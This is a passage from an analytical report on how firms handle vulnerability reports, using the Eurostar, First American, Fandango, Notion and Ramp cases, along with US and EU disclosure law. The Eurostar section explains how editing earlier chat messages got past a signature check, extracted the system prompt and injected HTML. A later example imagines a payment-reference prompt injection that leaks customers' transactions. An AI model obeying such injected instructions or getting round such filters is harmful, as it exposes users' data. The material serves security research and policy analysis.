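In Ramp's case, PromptArmor waited until 44 days after the fix to publish. The delay did customers little harm because the product was hosted and they had nothing to install. The later publicity could still confuse them about whether the flaw remained. PromptArmor's title used the present tense, and AI Productivity wrote that the feature "is vulnerable", although Ramp had fixed it six weeks earlier. PromptArmor's article does give the date of the fix near the top.

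PromptArmor's decision to publish the ChatGPT flaw after 19 days is harder to judge. CERT/CC allows 45 days, and a coordinator or another reporting channel might have reached someone at OpenAI in the remaining time. PromptArmor described a working attack on an extension with more than 185,000 downloads before there was a fix. It argued that users needed the information to judge the risk, and it told administrators which setting restricts access to the extension. The article got a response after three earlier messages had not, which partly supports the decision to publish. That is a reason to try harder to reach vendors that don't reply, and perhaps to set a shorter deadline for them, but it doesn't show that 19 days is a sensible general limit.

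Notion replied through its programme that there was nothing to repair and closed PromptArmor's report, so PromptArmor no longer had the usual reason to wait before publishing. It published nine days later. Notion's team contacted PromptArmor the same day and had the main repair running that night.

Publishing was risky for PromptArmor because Notion's programme asks researchers not to discuss any vulnerability outside it without the company's express consent, even after a fix. PromptArmor mentions no consent in its timeline, so its article may have fallen outside Notion's safe harbour. Notion apparently did not object, but a more cautious researcher might have kept quiet, and the leak would have stayed open. A firm could avoid this by promising that anyone whose report it closes as "not applicable" may publish after giving its security team a week's notice directly. Such notice would probably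 have led Notion to fix the flaw before publication.

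## Eurostar: a lost report and an accusation of blackmail

Eurostar, which runs high-speed trains between Britain and mainland Europe, was more hostile to Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, than Notion had been to PromptArmor. The firm used Eurostar's published disclosure policy to report four flaws in its customer chatbot. Nobody answered, and when the firm persisted, a Eurostar security executive reportedly suggested that its persistence could amount to blackmail.

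### A check on the latest message only

Ross Donald, who leads a team of testers at Pen Test Partners, found the flaws while using Eurostar's website. Eurostar had not hired the firm to test it.

The chatbot answered general questions that customers typed in their own words. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the intended safeguard, in which filters checked each new message before it reached the model. A message that passed could get a cryptographic signature, a code that lets the server confirm the message was approved.

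But the server checked the signature on only the latest message. The earlier ones were in the customer's browser, where the customer could edit them. Donald could therefore send a harmless new message along with an older one that he had changed into something the filters would have blocked. The server approved the new message and passed the whole conversation to the model.

This let Donald get the model to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions Eurostar had given it) and the name of the underlying model. In the prompt, Eurostar instructed the model to write links to help articles in HTML, and the chat window displayed whatever HTML the model returned. Donald could therefore also put a working script in an answer, as Positive Security did at its bank. The script ran only in his own browser.

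The fourth finding was that the server accepted conversation and message IDs such as "1" or "hello", although each ID was supposed to be a UUID, a long string that is in practice unique. Donald thought an attacker might be able to plant a script in one conversation and have it appear in another customer's chat, but he did not try this.

### From June to December

Pen Test Partners e-mailed its report on 11 June 2025 and sent a reminder on 18 June, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, but received no reply. On 7 July, the date given in Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the firm reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. Eurostar replied that the firm should use the disclosure programme, which it had already done on 11 June.

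Eurostar then said it had no record of the report. After receiving it, the company had outsourced its disclosure programme and opened a new page with a form. A 2025 version of Eurostar's *Responsible Disclosure* page gives an e-mail address for reports, which a 2026 version replaces with a link to a separate site.

The change of programme explains why the new system had no record of the e-mail, but not why nobody answered it. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the message. Ramp also blamed a change of programme for a similar delay, but there is no report of Ramp accusing anyone.

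Hackread and City AM write that Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail, while SiliconANGLE writes that the executive suggested further attempts to draw attention to the problem could be interpreted as blackmail. All three rely on Pen Test Partners' account, and Eurostar's published statements do not address the remark. Donald replied in his blog post that blackmail requires a threat and that he and his colleagues had made none.

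The lost report may help explain the remark. An executive who did not know about the June e-mails would have seen only a stranger on LinkedIn pressing for action on a security problem. Eurostar's policy also reserves the right to deal "appropriately" with extortion attempts but does not define them. These circumstances do not excuse the remark, because a search of the old mailbox would have turned up two polite e-mails.

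The accusation was also serious for these researchers, because blackmail is a crime and the policy page contained no safe harbour. On that page, Eurostar promised only to deal "promptly" with reports that followed its rules, and set no deadline for a reply. It also told people who reported flaws to keep everything they learned about its systems confidential, with no end date. Read literally, that rule would forbid them from ever publishing a finding.

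Pen Test Partners published on 22 December, 194 days after its first e-mail. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule it could have published on 26 July. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald wondering whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Perhaps his demonstrations had stopped working and he could not tell what Eurostar had changed. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly addressed "any issues identified during early testing". Outsiders cannot check this without a date for the repair, and it is odd to call the response prompt when the people who reported the flaws heard nothing for four weeks.

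### Were these vulnerabilities at all?

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool that attacks language models to find weaknesses, objected to the report. On his website, mldangelo, he argues that most of what Donald found was normal behaviour for a language model or advice on good engineering, plus one minor web bug. For D'Angelo, a vulnerability generally requires that someone cross a security boundary, for example by reaching another user's account, and that the reporter demonstrate harm. He would have changed his mind if Donald had read other customers' chats, altered a booking, run a script in someone else's browser or shown a complete attack with a real effect.

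Both men have a professional interest in AI security. Pen Test Partners sells security testing and gains from publicity about flaws. D'Angelo's tool is more useful if people take weaknesses in language models seriously, so he has no obvious reason to play them down.

D'Angelo asks what an attacker gains from the guardrail bypass. The chatbot had no tools and no private data, so a user who got past the filters could only make it produce different text for himself. That is a fair description of the harm, which was small at the time and would be the same for a jailbreak. But most jailbreaks work by misleading the model, while this bypass relied on a software defect. Eurostar's server failed to check signatures it had created. An engineer can reproduce the fault every time and fix it by checking every message or by keeping the conversation on the server, so the usual reason for rejecting jailbreak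 reports, that nobody can properly fix jailbreaks, does not apply.

D'Angelo's argument is strongest on the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, and xAI publishes those for its Grok chatbot. A leaked prompt matters if it contains a password or if the firm relies on the prompt staying secret to keep data safe, and Donald reported neither. Willing argues that knowing how a chatbot works could help someone plan a later attack, but so could a lot of harmless information.

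He accepts that the script in the answer was a real security bug, but rates its severity low because Donald could use it only against himself. HackerOne's standard rules exclude such findings unless they affect other accounts. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) also notes that the injected output could reach only Donald.

The same bug can be serious in another chatbot, as it was at Positive Security's bank once a stranger could deliver the code. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how prompt injection and the same kind of script flaw at the computer maker Lenovo let attackers steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. Nobody has shown a way to deliver the code to a victim at Eurostar. D'Angelo himself says the bug would matter if a support agent opened the conversation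 or the system replayed the chat to someone else. Eurostar could have quickly checked whether either was possible, but Donald could not easily see inside its systems.

The **unverified identifiers** are the hardest finding to judge because the evidence is incomplete. If Eurostar used the usual random UUIDs, which have 2^122 possible values, an attacker could not realistically guess a real customer's identifier. Even with a billion stored conversations, one guess would succeed with a probability of about 2 × 10^−28. An attacker could instead choose an easy identifier, such as "hello", and store a script under it, but would then have to make the victim's browser load that conversation. Donald called this a "clear path" to a more serious attack, which is too strong a claim because he had not tested it.

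D'Angelo demands demonstrated harm, but a rule that counts only such harm would reward researchers who ignore limits on testing. He acknowledges that testing access to other users' chats would have been out of scope, and Eurostar's policy prohibited reporters from putting customer data at risk. Donald might still have learned more, without involving anyone else's data, by opening a conversation in one browser and trying to load it in a second.

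D'Angelo is therefore mostly right about severity, and the two men disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Donald wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious" and worried more about Eurostar later connecting the chatbot to bookings or accounts. D'Angelo's test is reasonable for deciding how much to pay for a report or how widely to publicise it, but it is too strict for deciding whether to read one. All four findings arrived in the same e-mail, and Eurostar could not know they were minor until someone opened it.

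### What Eurostar said about customer data

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", because a customer login protects all data. Donald's findings support the first claim. He wrote that prompt injection had not exposed other users' data, and he reported no connection to bookings or accounts.

The point about the login is less reassuring, because a script running in a customer's page may be able to use her login, as at Positive Security's bank. At Eurostar, that would have depended on how the chat window was built into the site, and an attacker would still have needed a way to deliver the script. Customers may also type personal details into a chat, and the question about identifiers concerned those conversations. None of this shows that anyone's data leaked.

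### What the publicity was about

The flaws were newsworthy even without the accusation of blackmail. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* covers the technical findings and Eurostar's denial, but does not mention blackmail. Hackaday's article is almost entirely about how the attack worked, and adds only that Eurostar could have responded better.

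In other articles, Eurostar's treatment of the researchers is a large part of the story. Hackread and SiliconANGLE put the blackmail accusation in their headlines. Willing and City AM lead with the chatbot but give the lost report and the accusation sections of their own. City AM adds that for weeks nobody at Eurostar "seemed willing to listen". Four of these six articles therefore give readers a reason to think badly of Eurostar that is unrelated to its software.

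A quick reply from Eurostar would probably not have kept the case out of the press, since Pen Test Partners could have published once Eurostar had fixed the flaws. But the story would have been much less interesting, because it would have been about a company that repaired some small faults in an experimental chatbot. In Positive Security's case, the bank quickly fixed a far more dangerous flaw and was never publicly named. That is only one comparison, and Positive Security may have had other reasons for withholding the name.

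### Is there any evidence of a lasting cost?

None of the six articles reports a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers, so the only documented damage is the coverage itself. Willing argues that customers judge a firm partly by how it responds to people who warn it of a risk, but gives no figures showing that Eurostar's customers did.

Eurostar's results don't show whether the publicity hurt its business. It carried a record 20 million passengers in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *Eurostar hits 20 million passengers a year, a first in its history* (2026). Voyages d'Affaires' *Eurostar* reports that turnover rose 1.7% to €2 billion, while operating earnings before depreciation fell 2.6% to €337 million. But Pen Test Partners published its findings nine days before the end of that year, when almost all of these passengers had already travelled. Even later figures would be weak evidence,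 because Eurostar has a monopoly on passenger trains through the Channel Tunnel, and annoyed customers can't switch to another train company between London and Paris. Customers of a payment firm usually can switch, so the same publicity might cost such a firm more, though the Eurostar case doesn't show how much.

The accusation may also make researchers less willing to report flaws. Someone who reads that a firm answered a report with talk of blackmail may keep the next finding private or publish it without warning. No evidence shows that this has happened to Eurostar, and it would be hard to detect because a firm cannot count reports that nobody sends. Donald asked "how many disclosures were lost during this process", and Eurostar could find out by reading the old mailbox, if it still has it.

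## First American: penalties for a flaw left unfixed

First American, the second-largest title insurer in the United States, paid two fines totalling $1,487,616 after leaving a known vulnerability on its website for more than five months. None of the coverage of Eurostar reports a fine. The First American flaw became public in 2019 and did not involve AI. But New York's regulator took sworn testimony from employees, so outsiders know far more about what went wrong inside First American than inside Eurostar or Ramp.

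### One digit in a web address

A title insurer protects a home buyer or mortgage lender if someone else turns out to have a claim on the property. To do so, it collects a lot of personal information, including bank statements, tax records and Social Security numbers. First American kept the documents containing this information in one repository and shared them through a web application called EaglePro, which emailed the recipient a link.

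Each link contained a document number, and the company numbered its documents in sequence. Anyone with one link could change a digit and read a stranger's document without logging in, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020). By contrast, the bakery in the earlier example needed a genuine key to read the florist's sales records.

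The journalist Brian Krebs broke the story on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2019), reporting that about 885 million files were exposed, the oldest from 2003. Most of them probably contained nothing sensitive. In April 2018 the repository held 753 million documents, and employees had marked 65 million as containing nonpublic personal information. But 30% of a sample of 1,000 unmarked documents also contained such information. If that sample was representative, about 200 million sensitive documents were unmarked.

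### What the company knew from December 2018

First American's own testers found the flaw in December 2018 during a penetration test, an authorised mock attack. On 17 December one of them e-mailed EaglePro's developers, whose manager agreed they should deal with it "as soon as possible". The full report followed on 11 January 2019, with screenshots and a warning that Google had indexed more than 5,000 of the exposed documents.

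New York's charges give the most detailed account of the next four months. They are allegations, which the department amended before settling the case. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, made similar findings on the main points.

The testers rated the flaw medium because they believed EaglePro did not carry personal information. They had opened ten exposed documents and found no personal information in them. If 30% of documents are sensitive, ten chosen at random will all be harmless less than 3% of the time (0.7^10), so the testers' sample was probably not random. They were finding documents through Google, which would tend to index links that staff had shared on purpose, and staff had been told not to share sensitive documents that way. The flaw also exposed all the documents that staff had not shared. The testers recommended a wider check,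 but the developers never made one.

The company's policy allowed 45 days to repair a flaw rated medium. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary of the SEC's findings, *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021), an apparent clerical error then changed the rating in the tracking system from "medium" to "low", a rating that allowed 90 days. Counting from the January report, this moved the deadline from 25 February to 11 April. The company missed that date too, and nobody asked the chief information security officer to approve an exception. New York alleges that the person responsible for the repair was a new employee with little security experience, who received a list of mostly minor problems and never saw the test report.

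The clerical error therefore explains the delay only until 11 April. The flaw stayed open for another 43 days.

### The developer who could not get an answer

Ben Shoval, a property developer in Washington state, noticed the flaw in a link First American had sent him. He told Krebs he had had little luck getting a response from the company. He had probably been trying for less than two months, because his link came from a transaction in April 2019. New York alleges that Krebs and a second person, presumably Shoval, contacted the company repeatedly in the days before the story appeared.

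According to the SEC (2021), Krebs warned First American on the morning of Friday 24 May 2019. By 2 p.m. Eastern time, the company had shut down the site that served the documents, a step it could have taken in December 2018.

First American's testers had found the flaw five months earlier, so a working channel for outside reports would not have revealed it to the company. But Krebs easily found Social Security numbers and bank details that the testers had missed, the evidence needed to correct the severity rating. Firms often close a second report of a known flaw as a duplicate. This case is a good reason to read such reports before closing them, because the second reporter may know more about the harm.

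### What executives told the public

First American told the press that it had learned of a "design defect" and taken "immediate action". On 28 May it sent the SEC a press release reporting "no preliminary indication of large-scale unauthorized access to customer information".

The executives who approved these statements did not know that the company had found the flaw months earlier and missed its own deadline for fixing it. The chief information security officer and the chief information officer learned this shortly after Krebs made contact. They then attended many meetings with the executives responsible for disclosure, but the SEC found that they did not tell the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

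Later evidence makes the 28 May statement look optimistic. New York's charges cite the company's analysis, which found that automated programs had opened more than 350,000 documents without authorisation in eleven months. The company's logs went back only to June 2018, so nobody can say what happened in the previous three and a half years. ALTA's *First American Reaches Cybersecurity Settlement With New York* (2023), from the title insurers' trade association, reports that First American identified 32 consumers whose personal information someone had probably accessed. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the documents the programs opened were harmless, or if the company counted affected consumers very narrowly.

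### The two legal grounds

The SEC settled first, in an order that NYU Law dates to 14 June 2021. Its case centred on the executives' ignorance. It relied on Rule 13a-15(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires listed companies to maintain procedures for getting information to the people who decide what to disclose. The SEC did not charge First American with having the flaw or with deceiving investors. The company paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings.

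New York's case concerned the protection of the data. It was the first enforcement action by the state's Department of Financial Services under Part 500, its cybersecurity rule for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. The 2020 charges cited six sections of the rule, including those on encryption and staff training. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Cyber(in)security*, the consent order of 27 November 2023 found violations of only two, one on written security policies and the other on limiting access to nonpublic information. First American paid $1 million.

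Neither law requires a bug bounty, and neither penalty was for failing to answer Shoval. But both authorities criticised First American for not following its own written policies. This could tempt firms to write looser policies that promise only "best efforts", so that they have no deadlines to miss.

The fines were small for a company of this size. Together, the two penalties equaled about two hours of the First American group's 2019 revenue, which was $6.2 billion. The proceedings ended four and a half years after Krebs's article and may well have cost the company more than the fines, though the regulators' documents do not list its legal costs.

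### Fandango and Credit Karma

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has come closer to treating a missing disclosure process as an offence. In March 2014 it announced settlements with Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, and Credit Karma, a fintech that shows people their credit scores. According to the FTC (2014), both had switched off the check that confirms a mobile app is connected to the company's real server. An attacker on the same public Wi-Fi network could pose as the server and collect card details from Fandango's customers or Social Security numbers from Credit Karma's.

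Only the Fandango complaint alleges that the company lacked an adequate process for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders. *Mobile Enforcement Continues to be APPealing to the FTC* (Hutnik, 2014) marks this allegation "Fandango only". According to the law firm Ifrah Law, a security researcher tried to warn Fandango in December 2012. Another law firm, BakerHostetler, explains that Fandango's customer service system misclassified the warning as a password reset request and marked it as resolved. The app stayed vulnerable until February 2013.

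At Credit Karma, the warning did reach someone who could act on it. A user reported the flaw in January 2013, and the company fixed its iPhone app that month. A month after the warning, it released an Android app with the same flaw. The FTC blamed inadequate testing and supervision of the outside firm that built the apps. To prevent such repeats, CISA advises searching for the whole class of error, not only the reported instance.

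Neither company paid a fine, according to Nextgov's *Feds* (2014). Both accepted independent security assessments every other year for 20 years, under final orders that the FTC (2014) approved that August. The orders also require each company to have a security programme that covers how it reviews and responds to vulnerability reports from outsiders. Credit Karma took on this duty even though the FTC had not accused it of lacking a process for such reports. At the time, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000.

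These cases do not establish that a firm breaks US law merely by having no reporting channel. The FTC argued that Fandango's failings together amounted to unreasonable security, and that Fandango had made false promises in its app about protecting card data. Because Fandango settled, no court decided whether the missing reporting process alone would have broken the law.

Hogan Lovells' *FTC Says Listen Up When Vulnerability Reports Come In* nevertheless describes a later case, against the hardware maker ASUS, in which unanswered vulnerability reports were one of the FTC's main concerns. DFRLab (2024), a research group, reviewed 47 of the FTC's cybersecurity cases and lists failure to monitor such reports among the practices that have led to complaints. A firm without a channel for vulnerability reports therefore gives the FTC more evidence that its security was unreasonable.

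### How the US rules have changed

New York amended Part 500 in November 2023, the month it settled with First American, and the last of the new requirements took effect in November 2025. Section 500.5 now requires firms to have a monitoring process that promptly informs them of new vulnerabilities, and to fix vulnerabilities in good time, prioritizing them by risk. First American's delay would be easier to charge under this wording, and a firm could not avoid the requirement by leaving deadlines out of its own policy. The section does not mention reports from outsiders, but a firm that never reads its security mailbox would have trouble showing that its process keeps it promptly informed.

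Part 500 also requires firms to notify the department within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, including one at an outside supplier. A vulnerability report does not normally trigger this requirement, because a weakness alone is not an incident. It would apply if, for example, the firm found that someone had used the flaw to take customer data and the firm had to notify another public authority.

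The SEC's incident rule, adopted in July 2023, works in a similar way. It gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they decide it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An unexploited flaw would not usually qualify. Companies may withhold technical details that would hamper the repair, so the rule does not force them to publish a working attack.

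The SEC's theory in First American has become harder to use since 2021. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a disclosure-controls claim against the software maker SolarWinds, which had rated the severity of two security incidents too low. The judge reasoned that a company can have a sound system and still make mistakes applying it. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. First American's position was weaker than SolarWinds's because the SEC found that it had no disclosure controls for cybersecurity. But a firm with a decent procedure and one clerical error could now defend itself better.

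There is no well-known case in which a US regulator has penalised a financial firm for ignoring a report of a vulnerability in an AI system. The nearest examples involve a model's behaviour. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included its AI lending model treating some groups of applicants unfairly. Unfair treatment is a flaw in the broad sense, but the case concerned consumer protection and fair lending law.

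Ordinary security cases have continued, however. National Law Review describes an FTC order against Illuminate, an education technology company. Its supplier had flagged numerous vulnerabilities almost two years before a hacker took data on 10.1 million students. The lawyer Ashden Fein reports a ten-year order against Illusory Systems. The order covers the company's claims about protecting customers' financial assets and requires it to return money recovered after a breach.

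### An ignored report about a bank's assistant

Suppose a researcher tells a listed bank with a New York licence that text in a payment reference can make the bank's AI assistant send a customer's recent transactions to an outside server. An engineer tries the attack ten times, sees no data leave and rates the report as low. Nobody looks at it again until a journalist publishes the finding six months later, and the bank announces that it "acted immediately".

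The SEC's reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI systems, because it concerns how information moves inside a company rather than the kind of software that failed. If the people who wrote the announcement did not know about the researcher's report, the bank would have a problem like First American's. Its defence would depend on whether it had no procedure for passing such reports to senior managers, or had one that failed once, as at SolarWinds. The bank could guard against this by searching for earlier reports of the same flaw, including closed ones, before making any public statement about it.

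New York's reasoning applies less directly to the bank's assistant. At First American, strangers opened documents they had no right to see. Here the customer is logged in and the assistant reads only her own transactions, so the bank can argue that its access controls worked. The department could reply that the assistant had access it did not need, or that it should not have been able to send data out. The department might have a stronger argument about risk assessment. First American had wrongly classified EaglePro as an application that did not contain nonpublic information, and a bank would make the same mistake if it classified an assistant that could read account records as a help page.

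First American could have fixed its flaw by requiring a login, so New York did not have to consider in 2019 how the duty to fix vulnerabilities in good time applies when no complete fix exists. A bank has no equally complete fix for prompt injection, but a regulator could still reasonably expect it, within weeks, to block the route by which the data could leave. The engineer's ten tries would be a poor reason to wait because, like the ten harmless documents, they were too small a test to support a low rating.

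The FTC generally has no authority over banks, so the Fandango precedent matters more to fintechs without a bank charter. Reports sent to these companies could be lost in a new way, because a good report of a prompt injection quotes the attack text, and an automated mail filter might discard the message as an attack. If an AI system sorts the mail, the quoted text could change how it classifies the report. A person should therefore read everything sent to the security address.

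New York's cybersecurity rule would not help a customer if her bank's assistant had merely given her the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment. Consumer protection law might still apply, especially if the bank kept giving customers the same answer after a warning. A bank that also operates in Europe would have separate duties under EU law.

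## What EU law requires of financial firms and software makers

EU law assigns disclosure duties by role. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, payment firms, insurers and other financial entities, even if another company wrote their software. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected hardware in any industry. The AI Act also has a reporting duty, mainly for firms that develop AI for sensitive uses such as credit scoring. A payment firm that publishes its own phone app is both a financial entity and a manufacturer, so it may have to report the same attack under both DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act.

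### DORA's rules on vulnerabilities

DORA has applied since January 2025. Its detailed rules on vulnerabilities are in Article 10 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Vulnerability and patch management* (2024). Financial entities must have procedures for the "responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities" to clients, counterparties and the public. They must record every vulnerability they detect in their systems, monitor its resolution and verify the repair. They must also set deadlines for installing patches and have an escalation procedure for deadlines they can't meet. That procedure is meant to prevent what happened at First American, which missed its own deadline without anyone asking for an exception.

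The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in an asset, system, process or control that someone can exploit. This is broad enough to cover a weakness that lets an attacker take over a bank's assistant through a payment reference, even if no patch exists. The definition does not cover an assistant that gives customers the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, because there is nothing for an attacker to exploit.

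Article 10 covers what a firm tells others but does not require it to accept reports from researchers, so a bank with no contact address for security reports could comply with the wording. Such a bank would find it harder to meet the duty to maintain "relevant and trustworthy information resources" about vulnerabilities, since a supervisor could reasonably ask why these did not include outside reports. The article also does not specify which vulnerabilities a firm must disclose or how soon, so a bank could adopt a procedure of telling customers only about flaws that have already harmed them.

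Article 14 of DORA requires financial entities to have crisis communication plans for disclosing at least major incidents or vulnerabilities to clients and counterparts, and to the public "as appropriate". They must make at least one person responsible for carrying out the communication strategy and dealing with the media. Their internal policies must also distinguish between staff who handle an incident and staff who need to know about it. At First American, the executives who approved the press statements lacked information they needed.

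Article 10 also requires a financial entity to check whether its IT suppliers handle vulnerabilities in their services and whether they report at least the critical ones to the entity, along with statistics and trends. The entity must ask suppliers to investigate relevant vulnerabilities, find the root causes and take mitigating action. A company that provides ongoing access to a language model through an API fits the definition of such a supplier.

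This requirement may be hard to meet with the large AI labs, which do not publish all their fixes. A bank needs a contract that gives it the right to this information, and a small fintech may not have the bargaining power to get one.

### When an incident is major, and how fast to report it

DORA does not require a firm to report every vulnerability to its supervisor. The mandatory reports concern major incidents. Elvinger Hoss (2025), a Luxembourg law firm, lists Delegated Regulation 2025/301 as the source of the time limits:

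- The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it became aware of the incident. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision.
- The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification.
- The final report is due within a month of the intermediate report.

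If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, Article 19 of DORA also requires the firm to inform them without undue delay and explain what it has done to limit the harm.

Firms can find it hard to decide whether an attack on an assistant is a major incident. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses. It is also major if it passes two other thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, costs above €100,000, or an impact in at least two member states.

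Suppose instructions hidden in a payment reference make an AI assistant leak the transactions of 40 customers. The attacker never logged in, and the assistant used only the access the firm had given it. The firm could argue that there was no unauthorised access, much as the bank in the New York example could argue that its access controls worked. A supervisor could reply that the attacker used unauthorised instructions to obtain data he had no right to see. The supervisor's reading seems better, because the result for customers is the same as after a break-in. A firm that is unsure has little to gain by waiting, since failing to report may break the law and an unnecessary report only creates some paperwork.

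DORA sets no maximum fine for financial entities and leaves the penalties to the member states.

### The 24-hour rule for software makers

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, even when the resulting incident is small. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security.

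ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

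The 14 days begin once a "corrective or mitigating" measure is available, so they can begin without a full repair. This matters for AI because a prompt injection may never be fully repaired, since it may be impossible to stop the model from following hidden instructions. A firm that blocks the route by which data leaves has a mitigating measure, so its final report falls due even though the weakness in the model remains. The reporting article sets no deadline for the measure itself.

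The 24 hours start when a firm "becomes aware", which may be later than when a report arrives. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission interprets this phrase in line with two earlier EU texts, one of them on personal data breaches. Under those texts, a firm must promptly assess any warning it receives, and it is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that something reportable has happened. An unread e-mail probably does not start the 24 hours, but a firm that left a warning unread for 23 days, as Ramp did, would struggle to show that it had assessed the warning promptly.

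Outsiders may find it hard to check when a firm knew about a flaw. *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, lists the fields for reporting exploited vulnerabilities. These include an automatic time stamp for the report but no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the vulnerability. An authority that doubted a firm's account would have to ask for internal records, as New York did with First American.

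ENISA's platform for these reports opened on 11 September, the day the duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed three days later that it was live. The first version had no programming interface, so staff had to type each report into a web form. Registration takes a few minutes, and a firm can file up to 20 reports before the authorities verify that the person filing represents it. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, only reports filed on the platform count. Ireland's authority accepts e-mail only as an interim alert, and only when ENISA has declared the platform offline.

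Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. ENISA usually sees the report at the same time, and the CSIRT passes it to the CSIRTs in other countries where the product is available. A report filed in the wrong country may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to file again.

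Sharing reports this widely makes a leak more likely, which may worry a firm that has agreed an embargo with a researcher. Article 16 of the Act therefore lets the CSIRT delay passing on a report for as long as strictly necessary. An ongoing coordinated disclosure is listed as a possible reason. In narrower circumstances, ENISA also receives only part of the report at first. The firm must still report to the CSIRT on time.

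The reports normally stay confidential, but the manufacturer must inform affected users. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes this duty as based on risk, with no general duty to tell the public. If the manufacturer does not warn users in good time, the CSIRT can do so.

### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", meaning software or hardware together with the remote data processing it depends on. The Commission published its guidance on this definition on 27 July 2026. National authorities will probably follow the guidance, but it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

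The EU Cyber Resilience Act treats a banking app that customers install on their phones as a product, even if it is free, but generally not an AI service that people use only through a web browser. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the final guidance as covering software that users obtain and run on their own systems, and excluding software they access remotely unless it supports a product's functions. Bunq's assistant is therefore covered because it appears inside the bank's app. Ramp Sheets, a hosted spreadsheet with nothing to install, would probably fall outside the Act if Ramp offered it in the EU.

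The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats the remote software behind the app as part of the product if it meets two conditions. The app must depend on the remote processing for at least one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or had it made to order.

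The draft applies these tests to a bank. The interface between the app and the bank's systems passes both, so it is part of the product. The transaction ledger is not, because it does not interact directly with the app. A support chat licensed from another company passes only the first test. The bank must treat it as a third-party component, which means assessing the risks, checking the supplier and limiting how the chat can affect the rest of the app. One risk in the draft is that an attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank, as Blue41 showed with Bunq's assistant. The final guidance also covers banking apps, according to Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

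The same reasoning suggests that when a fintech uses a licensed model over an interface, the code it wrote to run its assistant is part of its app, and the model is a component. The model probably remains a component after some fine-tuning, because the draft puts "slightly modified versions" of a standard service in the same category. The fintech is responsible for the whole product, including the risks the model brings into it. The model's maker is not a manufacturer of the app, because it provides a remote service.

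The maker's position changes if it publishes its own phone app. The model then passes both tests, because the app can't answer anything without it and the maker developed both. The Act can therefore cover the same model when a customer uses it through the maker's app but not when a bank calls it over an interface. Because the Act regulates products, the maker has no duty under it to report an attack that happened only in the bank's app.

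Ordinary interfaces raise a similar problem. The flaw that let a bakery read a florist's sales records was in an API that shops' own software could use. If only the shops' software used it, the API would be a remote service and the Act would probably not apply. If the payment firm's phone app also relied on it, the API would be part of a product.

In comments on the draft guidance, the German Banking Industry Committee (2026) objected that the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps significantly with DORA, making both laws hard to implement. One attack can indeed require two sets of reports to different authorities on different timetables. But an attack on a few customers may not be a major incident under DORA, and if banks were exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, they would then not have to file any security report. A shared form would remove most of the burden without losing that information.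 The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the two laws fit together.

### The duties and fines that start in December 2027

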